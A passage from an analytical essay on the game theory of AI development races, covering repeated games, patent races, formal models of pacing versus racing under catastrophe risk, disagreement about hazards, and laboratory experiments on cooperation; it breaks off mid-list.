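### When the end comes into view

When players know which round is last, they can reason backward from it, and this destroys cooperation. Axelrod avoided the problem in his second tournament by announcing a small, constant chance that the game would end after each move. In a race, the chance that the game will end probably rises as developers approach a decisive capability, and they bring the end closer by going faster.

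Suppose A values next round's payoff at 95 percent of this round's, provided there is a next round. With the standard payoffs, grim trigger needs a δ of at least 1/2, so it deters A only while the chance of another round is at least 53 percent. If both companies expect that chance to fall below 53 percent at some stage of development and stay there, they expect to race from that stage on. They can still sustain restraint before then, as long as neither can tell when the stage will arrive. Once they can tell, the stage works like a known last round, and reasoning backward from it gives both companies reason to race now. An uncertain end therefore protects cooperation better early in a race than late, when the systems are most capable.

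Backward reasoning can also help rivals stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms can leave the race for good, and its rival sees this immediately. Advancing the technology raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once the technology reaches a certain level, the risk is so high that a firm left alone in the race would stop at once. A firm that stops there knows its rival will follow, so in every equilibrium both have stopped by that point. This result depends on exits being permanent and immediately visible. An AI developer that pauses training can start again, so its rival has less reason to treat the pause as final.

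### Rounds with unusually high stakes

Every move in the tournaments had the same stakes. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) examines what happens when stakes vary, using firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market, which is worth most when demand is high. The others punish it by returning to competitive prices, and the profit it loses depends on average future demand. The gain from cheating therefore rises in a boom while the punishment stays the same, so collusion is hardest to maintain when current stakes are unusually high.

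The same calculation applies to restraint. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, a defector loses 2 in every later round, a total loss worth 18 today. Defection gains 2 in an ordinary round and 2k in a round with k times the usual stakes, so grim trigger deters it only if k is at most 9.

During a boom, the firms in the model keep cooperating but settle on a lower price, which reduces the temptation to cheat enough that nobody does. Rival developers could likewise keep a modest limit on pace when a strict one would fail, though a modest limit may be inadequate if the step with the highest stakes is also the most dangerous.

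Rotemberg and Saloner cite railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and the cement industry as cases that fit their theory. A broader study of manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little evidence of price wars in either booms or recessions, but prices in high-margin industries did move against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the theory predicts. This evidence is mixed, and it comes from markets where no boom could permanently settle the competition.

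The 1984 working-paper version of *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* treats each period's demand as independent of the last. In AI, the stakes may grow steadily. If they grow by 5 percent per round, the effective discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.945. This makes restraint easier, because a developer that defects now loses the benefits of cooperation in later rounds, when more is at stake. Restraint becomes difficult at the peak, when a developer believes that no later step will matter as much as the current one.

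### Leads that retaliation cannot undo

A player using tit for tat can always retaliate, because every round of the iterated game offers the same options. A developer that has fallen behind in a race may be unable to. Economists have studied this problem in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery takes most or all of the reward.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that must each accumulate a fixed amount of knowledge to finish. In each period a firm can stand still, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It learns about its rival's progress only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more knowledge gets the patent. If their knowledge is equal, each has an even chance of getting it.

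For example, suppose the patent is worth 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. If the firms are level with one step to go, both pay for two steps, and each expects 10/2 − 3 = 2. If one firm has one step left and the other has two, the leader expects 7 and the follower 0. A one-step lead is therefore worth 5 more than being level, or half the value of the patent. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then continues at the cheaper pace.

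An agreement on pace would be fragile under these conditions. If a company could gain two steps before its rivals noticed, those rivals would lose money by racing to catch up, so their threat to retaliate would not be credible. The defector would then expect nearly the full prize instead of a long joint race at P.

Fudenberg and colleagues also found conditions under which an arbitrarily small head start is enough to make the follower quit. The race must be profitable for one firm but not for two, and the follower must have no way to overtake. The leader will then be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. The follower would have to quit at that point, and because both firms foresee this, it quits at the beginning. Competition returns if the follower can overtake, for instance by completing an early stage of the research first through luck.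 It also returns if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because the follower may catch up before the leader reacts. Slow detection therefore makes a small lead less secure, as well as making defection more tempting.

How hard firms race depends on the gap between them. Harris and Vickers (1985) show in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* that the winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) find that when progress is uncertain, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. A developer with a secure lead may therefore be able to slow down without losing much, but if it slows enough for a rival to draw level, the race may become fiercer.

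Patent races exaggerate the problem in one respect, because the losing firm gets nothing. An AI developer in second place can still sell products and attract investment, so in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh give each firm a continuing profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A follower that keeps earning money has a reason to stay in the race and the means to retaliate.

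### The case for treating AI as a series of rounds

Frontier developers have already dealt with one another many times. They release competing models, bid for the same customers and hire from one another, and no release has yet settled the race. Repeated contact also gives them several ways to respond to a defection. If a company breaks a limit on pace, rivals can stop sharing safety findings with it or compete harder for its researchers, without matching its speed.

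Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and argue that AI competition has no finish line. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their evidence concerns companies. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but rivals learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Developers also copy through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had done this to its models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

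If knowledge spreads this quickly, q is low and V is small, because a defector loses its lead before it can do much with it. Arbel and Tokson add that customers switch easily between models and that companies change places on performance rankings every month. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades. In their view, those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy, while advances in AI spread through papers, public access to models and the movement of researchers.

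Being second can even be an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the benefits of moving first can push firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. Where the incentive to wait is strong, a firm may gain little by breaking an agreement to delay.

This evidence fits a series of rounds well, but it cannot rule out a decisive round later. A race with one decisive step near the end would also look like a series of indecisive releases until that step.

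Rivals can reduce the danger by dividing large steps into small ones. The economist Thomas Schelling gave this advice in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of two parties who each agree to make a large donation if the other does. If they give in small instalments instead, each can test the other's good faith without risking much. AI developers could similarly agree on a small increase in training scale and check that everyone had kept to it before allowing another.

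In the earlier example, a company that defects on a step with 20 times the usual stakes gains 40, more than the 18 it loses to retaliation. If the companies divide that step into four, each with five times the usual stakes, a company gains only 10 by defecting on one of them, and grim trigger can deter that defection.

Smaller steps also give a defector less time to win. Suppose a company that races for a year without a response has a 50 percent chance of winning the prize, or about 16 percent per quarter if the chance is the same each quarter. If the companies check and respond every quarter, and payoffs and discounting scale with the shorter period, the largest prize at which restraint holds rises from 41 to about 124. If the joint race that follows a failed defection can still produce a winner, it rises only from 34 to 51. In both cases, the benefit depends on companies noticing a defection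 within the quarter, and no agreement can split a breakthrough that arrives all at once into smaller steps.

### How much faster AI research would make a lead decisive

Arbel and Tokson see one possible route to a durable lead in recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build better AI systems that then speed up the work further. They doubt that this would put one developer permanently ahead, because returns to research usually diminish and progress would still depend on chips and electricity. Their paper came out in May 2026. That September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he can see this work directly, but he gives no measured rate and makes the claim while arguing for a coordinated slowdown.

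Faster research makes a lead a larger advantage, but does not by itself make it permanent. If two developers follow the same path of progress three months apart, they stay three months apart however fast progress becomes. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 19 percent more capable than its rival. If it doubles every three months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, eight times as capable. The lead becomes decisive if the leader can use that advantage to keep the rival from following, for example by winning the customers and investment the rival needs to pay for computing power.

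If rivals match new capabilities as quickly as before, or faster, while research accelerates, knowledge is still spreading and later rounds remain worth protecting. If they take longer, the leader's gains are compounding faster than rivals can copy them. Release dates alone could give a misleading measure of this lag, because a developer may use a system internally for months before selling it. Both distillation and the example set by o1 depended on a public release, so a company that kept its strongest model for its own research would give rivals much less to copy.

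The chance of a sudden escape also depends on what limits progress. If developers mainly need more chips and power, a follower with enough money can keep up, so an escape is less likely. If progress comes mainly from AI systems finding better algorithms, a leader could pull away without building anything its rivals would notice. As long as the second-placed developers can raise money and keep their customers and researchers after a rival moves ahead, they can still retaliate, and a defector has to expect more rounds.

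## When the risk of a shared disaster makes restraint profitable

A developer may hold back because it fears retaliation, or because the race could end in a disaster that ruins the winner along with everyone else. In the matrices for a single encounter, this danger was a fixed loss. In several formal models, it instead depends on how much safety the rivals give up and how fast they go, so the models can be used to calculate how great the danger must be before a developer does better by holding back.

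### A race decided by skill and risk-taking

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; later published in *AI & Society*) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

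A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the basic version, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when n teams behave alike. The gain and the cost balance at

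s = μ/(en),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

| Hostility (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Disaster risk with 2 teams | Disaster risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 60% |

Adding teams increases the danger because a team bears the consequences of its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them. Hostility increases the danger because it makes losing worse. The danger falls when skill matters more, because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

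Extra teams can lower the risk of disaster, rather than raise it, if each team knows its own skill but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the disaster risk from 3 to 1.3 percent. With μ = 1, where skill matters less, the same change raises it from 56 to 72 percent.

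Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry among more firms increases the danger, but for a different reason. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed industry-wide pool is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect to lose from AGI. Mergers or limits on resources might therefore help in one market and do little good in another.

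The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have a collective action problem even though a disaster would hurt them all. With two teams and e = μ = 1, each expects a payoff of 0.25, but if both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5. However, a team facing a fully cautious rival does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot adjust it in response to a rival's.

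### Two firms that can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow such responses by letting two firms change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, advances at a fixed rate g. This rate is between 0, the speed of a firm that pauses, and 1, the speed of a firm that races. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold.

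Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster may strike at a given moment if none has struck yet. The hazard never falls as the distance above the threshold grows, and it persists during a pause until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Firms that have reached the threshold can avoid the danger by pacing, which means advancing at the same speed as safety, g.

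Before a disaster, a firm's profit is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), with α greater than β.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Profits grow at rate α − β if the firms race side by side and at g(α − β) if they pace together, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate.

The hazard may rise as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a joint race from the safety threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual hazard. Call it λ, and let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. Per unit of current profit, two equally capable firms on the threshold each get

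- 1/(r − g(α − β)) from joint pacing, and
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) from joint racing.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard is at least as large as the extra profit growth that racing brings, that is, when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

This comparison gives one cutoff, and the other is (1 − g)α. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs divide the possible hazards as follows.

| Speed of safety (g) | Permanent pacing fails | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | Universal racing is no longer an equilibrium |
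|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | λ below 0.5 | λ from 0.5 to 1.0 | λ above 1.0 |
| 0.9 | λ below 0.1 | λ from 0.1 to 0.2 | λ above 0.2 |

These results concern equilibria in which the firms respond only to their current capabilities and the position of the safety threshold, whatever happened earlier.

Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails because either firm can secure at least the joint-racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. A rival's threat to race in return does not deter it, because both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, the only possible outcome from a tie on the threshold is that both race forever, even when they can reward and punish past behaviour.

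The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival always races. While it is ahead, the leader alone determines the hazard, so it can avoid danger by pacing. It gives up 1 − g of capability for each unit of time it paces, and each unit of capability is worth α in profit growth. When λ exceeds (1 − g)α, slowing down for a while is profitable even though the rival will never reciprocate. The upper cutoff is higher than the lower one because a firm that slows down alone, rather than together with its rival, loses ground.

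A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the hazard by slowing down, because the rival then sets the frontier.

### Why expectations matter in the middle range

Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has a capability of 0.10. If the leader paces while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

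If the follower always races, the leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the follower catches up and then racing, so it races. If the follower would switch to pacing after catching up, the leader would get about 0.370 by pacing first, so it would pace. The danger and the profits are the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do.

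The leader does not need to be certain. If it gives probability p to the follower's cooperation, and can resume racing as soon as it learns otherwise, slowing first pays when

0.370p + 0.3396(1 − p) ≥ 0.3448,

which requires p to be about 17 percent or more. The required confidence is low because the leader risks little. It gives up a small lead and spends a short time going slower, in return for a chance at permanent safety.

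In games with two equilibria like these, it can matter what companies say they would do if others did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would support pausing on condition that all his rivals did the same. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. If these answers were sincere, they suggest that both men think the hazard is above the lower cutoff. They do not show whether either would slow down if a rival kept racing.

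The firms can also sustain pacing through grim trigger, in which each firm paces until the other races, then races permanently. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. Unlike in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the rival responds immediately, so a defector has no time to profit. A delay in noticing the defection would make pacing harder to sustain.

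Cooperation between firms does not guarantee safety, however. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the return to a firm's own development is high enough, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. An arrangement that benefits both firms may thus expose everyone else to more danger than the safest equilibrium would.

### Faster safety work, greater patience and an early start

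Faster progress in safety favours pacing because firms that wait for it give up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces both cutoffs to a fifth. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms don't get as far ahead of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first, under their assumption that each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the step before.

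Patience encourages restraint when the hazard rises during a race. A patient firm gives more weight to the later years, when the hazard is highest, so it faces a larger effective hazard. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the bad equilibrium, in which every firm races, can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

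Safety research that only makes the technology less dangerous at a given distance above the threshold can discourage restraint. With g = 0.5, firms facing a constant hazard of 0.6 can pace together safely. If a technical improvement lowers the hazard to 0.4, they can no longer sustain pacing permanently, and two firms that then race run an 86 percent risk of disaster within five units of time. Safety research that lets capability advance without danger, by contrast, encourages restraint.

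*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, calls this effect risk compensation. In its model, each side can deploy a technology at once or wait until it understands the risks better. In one example with low hostility, both sides always deploy fully if a full deployment has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, a much safer equilibrium becomes possible, in which neither side deploys while one is behind the other. Large enough improvements in safety still reduce the total risk, because a technology that almost never fails is fairly safe even when it is deployed recklessly.

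Restraint also has to start early enough to be worthwhile. Two tied firms that are already above the safety threshold must pause until the threshold catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, g = 0.5 and Fudenberg and Koh's other values, the pause is worthwhile only if it lasts at most about 0.12 units of time, which is roughly how long a joint race would take to raise profits by 13 percent. If safety has fallen further behind, both firms prefer to keep racing, even though they would have paced together had they started earlier.

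### When the danger comes from development itself

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger comes only from pushing the technology forward, which fits a training run that might go out of control. The danger disappears once both firms stop, and they keep the profits from what they have already built. A pause is therefore much more valuable than in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a system above the safety threshold remains dangerous while development is paused. That assumption fits an existing system that criminals might steal.

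A firm in *Racing to Ruin* compares the hazard with the proportional increase in profit from developing a little further. In every equilibrium, both firms stop at or before the point where a firm would stop if it believed that its equally advanced rival had just stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the leading firm develops at least as far as a monopolist would.

In one example, each firm gets a share of a prize. The prize grows as the firm's own technology improves, and the share depends on the difference between the two firms' technologies. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by 49 percent with each unit of development. If the prize is always split evenly, both limits are at about 1.0 units of development. If the shares respond strongly to a lead, the lower limit rises to about 1.9 and the upper limit to about 3.5, where the hazard has reached 0.8. Firms competing for market share can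 therefore develop the technology far past the point where a monopolist would stop.

But competition does not always add to the danger. With the form of profits used in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two competing firms stop where one alone would, because a rival's progress does not change the proportion by which a firm's own progress raises its profits. How much danger competition adds depends on how strongly a lead changes each firm's gain from going further, and the number of competitors alone does not determine that.

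### How far the results depend on their assumptions

The pacing results apply to two firms with the same profit function. In the example, the leader started with a small advantage, earning about 35 percent more than the follower. Waiting for a more distant follower takes longer and costs more. With the same values, pacing at once beats racing forever only if the leader earns no more than about 2.4 times as much as the follower. A company with a larger lead would have to accept a long period of slower growth and then share the market with an equal rival.

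Two companies could instead agree to keep the gap between them fixed and both advance at speed g. That would suit the leader better, but the follower could break the agreement without adding any danger, because the hazard depends only on the leader's capability. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower can also cause a disaster. A hostile follower close enough to win by cutting corners may be more dangerous than one that has caught up, so helping it draw level can sometimes reduce the risk. Real AI developers below the frontier can cause harm too, so the assumption that they add no danger is optimistic.

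In the model, the rate of safety progress, g, is also outside the firms' control. Real AI companies influence it, because they employ many safety researchers and control the computing power those researchers use. A slowdown that frees staff and computers for safety work would raise g and make further restraint cheaper. But safety research that moves the threshold benefits both firms, so each would like the other to pay for it. Firms may also misjudge where the threshold is. If pacing leaves some hazard, the comparison should count only the reduction in hazard.

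In a disaster, the firms lose only their own future profits, so the cutoffs are alarmingly high for everyone else. If racing adds 10 percentage points to annual profit growth, firms race until the effective hazard is about 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they took any of society's losses into account. If a firm counted a disaster as ten times the value of its own future profits, and the hazard were constant, both cutoffs would fall to a tenth, and a hazard of 1 percent a year would be enough to stop the racing. Executives who fear for their own lives and families may already think this way, but their investors may not.

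No one knows the effective hazard for frontier AI, and the parameter values in these examples only illustrate the mechanism, so the models cannot establish which of the three ranges AI companies are in. They are most useful for comparing the effects of changes, such as faster safety work or a larger lead.

### When firms disagree about the danger

Both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* know the hazard and agree on it, unlike AI developers. Under the formula in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a company that puts the probability of disaster at 5 percent faces a prisoner's dilemma, while a rival that puts it at 20 percent faces a stag hunt. The second company may offer to hold back if the first does, but the first sees no reason to accept.

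The same thing happens when the firms can respond to each other. Suppose g = 0.5, r = 3, α = 2 and β = 1, and two tied firms on the safety threshold hold different beliefs about a constant hazard.

| | Believed hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| Company B | 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 |

Company A wants to pace and company B wants to race. A cannot deter B by threatening to race, because B prefers a joint race. Once B races, A does better by racing too, since slowing down alone would cost it profits without making anyone safer. Both companies then race, which A considers disastrous, and this would happen even if A believed the hazard was much higher. An agreement to pace has to satisfy the company with the lowest estimate of the hazard, so a high average estimate is not enough.

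Differing estimates of the hazard make agreement harder in larger groups, even if nobody is biased. Suppose the true hazard is 0.6, the cutoff is 0.5, and each company independently estimates the hazard at 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, and pacing would be better for everyone. But the chance that every estimate is above the cutoff is 25 percent with two companies and about 3 percent with five.

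A company may also doubt whether its rival sees enough danger to ever stop. The last part of *Racing to Ruin* studies a similar doubt. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh call that type "crazy", but a firm that believed the hazard was negligible would behave the same way.

In the model, the outcome depends on trust, meaning the chance that the rival is willing to stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the chance that two willing firms never stop shrinks towards zero as trust increases. In a numerical example where news of a stop takes two units of time on average, the boundaries between these levels are at about 9 and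 17 percent. They are so low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as a joint race. With a smaller gain from stopping, firms would need more trust.

Companies cannot settle such disagreements just by telling each other how dangerous they think the technology is. A company that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the hazard, and one that wants to race has a reason to play it down. Evidence that both sides accept, such as results from a test they designed together, is harder to dismiss. Pacing would become possible only if such evidence raised B's estimate from 0.4 to at least 0.5.

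A and B can cooperate without settling their disagreement about the hazard. If safety progress sped up from g = 0.5 to 0.6, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.4, and B would be willing to pace. A could also compensate B. Per unit of current profit, A expects to gain 0.055 from joint pacing and B expects to lose 0.017, so a payment between those amounts would leave both better off by their own estimates.

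Alternatively, the companies could promise to slow down only if a specified warning sign appears. B thinks the sign will probably never appear, so it expects to give up little by promising. A expects to see the sign soon and values the promise highly. The arrangement protects them only if the sign appears before the disaster, early enough for safety work to catch up during a pause both companies would accept.

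## What experiments with people and AI models show

In the models described so far, players work out their best strategy and follow it. People often don't, and when a game has several equilibria, theory alone cannot predict which one they will reach. In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs and the chance of another round, and watch what people do.

### Cooperation in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for small amounts of money. After each round, a computer decides at random whether the game continues, and the chance of another round serves as δ. When a game ends, the players start another with new partners, so they can learn over many games.

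Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments. People cooperated more when δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but that alone did not lead most to cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating made sense even for a player quite unsure what the partner would do.

The risk of cooperating while the partner defects explains the difference. Suppose every player uses either grim trigger or permanent defection. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.6, just above grim trigger's threshold, a player who chooses grim trigger over permanent defection gains 1 if the partner also uses grim trigger and loses 1 if the partner always defects. Grim trigger therefore does better on average only if more than half of all partners use it. At δ = 0.9 the gain is 16 and the loss is still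 1, so a share of about 6 percent is enough.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette used 266 students in New York to test how much this matters. They set T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and varied R and δ, which was either 0.5 or 0.75.

| R | Lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium | Lowest δ at which it pays if half of all partners always defect |
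|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

With R = 32 and δ = 0.5, cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, and it fell to low levels as the students gained experience. In an earlier draft, from 2007, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation sometimes failed to grow even where it could be an equilibrium, and that meeting the stricter condition in the right-hand column did not guarantee cooperation either.

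Rival developers therefore probably need payoffs that favour restraint by a wide margin. The students could learn by trying cooperation with one partner after another, but a company that misjudges its rivals in an AI race may not be able to try again.

A known last round reduces cooperation in experiments, whereas theory predicts that it will eliminate cooperation altogether. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length, and found more cooperation when the end was random. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalysed earlier experiments on fixed-length games and added a new one with games of four and eight rounds. Many people cooperated at first, especially when the payoffs favoured it. With practice, they learned to cooperate up to a certain round and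 then defect. The first defection came earlier as they played more games, so cooperation unravelled as theory predicts, but only over time. An agreement between developers might therefore hold for much of its term even if they know when it will end.

### A race in which developers copy success

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) proposes a race model in which developers need no foresight and copy whatever has worked for others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with two kinds of developer, one always safe and the other always unsafe.

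Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. A safe developer pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. At each step they divide market income in proportion to their speeds. With a certain probability, customers find out that a developer has been unsafe, and it earns nothing from that step. Whoever finishes first wins a prize, which the developers share if they finish together. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p, the chance of a disaster. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with those of a randomly chosen rival, and the higher the rival's earnings are relative to its own, the more likely it is to copy the rival.

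When the prize is large and close, the income along the way hardly matters. Two unsafe developers share the prize as two safe ones do, but they earn it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. When p is above 1 − 1/s, both would do better if they were both safe.

For safety to spread, p must be higher than this. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, it wins three times as much on average by being unsafe, before counting its speed and the risk of disaster. For safety to spread, p must therefore be above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between them, unsafe development takes over even though every developer would be better off if all were safe.

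In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter, and the chance of being found out becomes important. The thresholds below follow from the model's payoffs with s = 1.5, a market income of 4 per step, and a safety cost of 1.

| Chance of being found out at each step | Disaster risk above which developers all earn more by being safe | Disaster risk above which safety spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% |
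| 25% | 47% | 40% |
| 50% | 33% | 0% |

Detection works well in a long race because unsafe developers depend on the income they would lose if caught. It has little effect in a short race, where a developer can still win the prize after customers find out it was unsafe. It would work better there if the penalty also took away the prize. With a 50 percent chance of detection, safe development spreads even where developers would earn more by taking risks, which Cimpeanu and colleagues count as a loss of useful innovation. But they include only the developers' earnings in their calculation, and the extra caution would be more worthwhile if unsafe development also harmed outsiders.

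Cimpeanu and colleagues mainly studied races in which some developers compete with many rivals and most compete with only a few. In simulations of short races, unsafe development was less common in these unequal networks than in networks where every developer had the same number of rivals. The developers with the most rivals tended to be safe, and others copied them. In a long race with 1,000 developers, forcing only the one with the most rivals to be safe usually made the whole population safe.

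This result may not apply to frontier AI, where a few companies all compete with one another. It also depends on well-connected developers earning more in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the advantage of unequal networks almost disappeared.

### People in an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the evolutionary model, tested a similar race with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

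In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

A winner could then lose all its earnings. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. Losers faced no risk. The maximum differed between three groups.

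| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how safely people acted at 60 percent and at 90 percent, though they had predicted before the experiment that people would act more safely at 90 percent. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either.

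The 10 percent group was added later, and its members acted unsafely significantly more often. But 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the difference may partly reflect who took part. In regressions that controlled for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

The rival's last move mattered more than the size of the risk. The odds that a participant would make an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. For example, a participant with a 50 percent chance of being unsafe after a safe choice would have a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis, and the effect was weaker and just short of statistical significance in another analysis that allowed for some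 pairs being more unsafe than others throughout. Still, the result fits the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where many people also copy their partner's last move.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, each step a participant was behind was associated with about 34 percent higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded the participant's first choice of the game. The pattern reversed after a participant made an unsafe choice, when those further ahead were more likely to make another.

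Fernández Domingos and Han then asked which of four strategies would spread if players copied success:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which is tit for tat.
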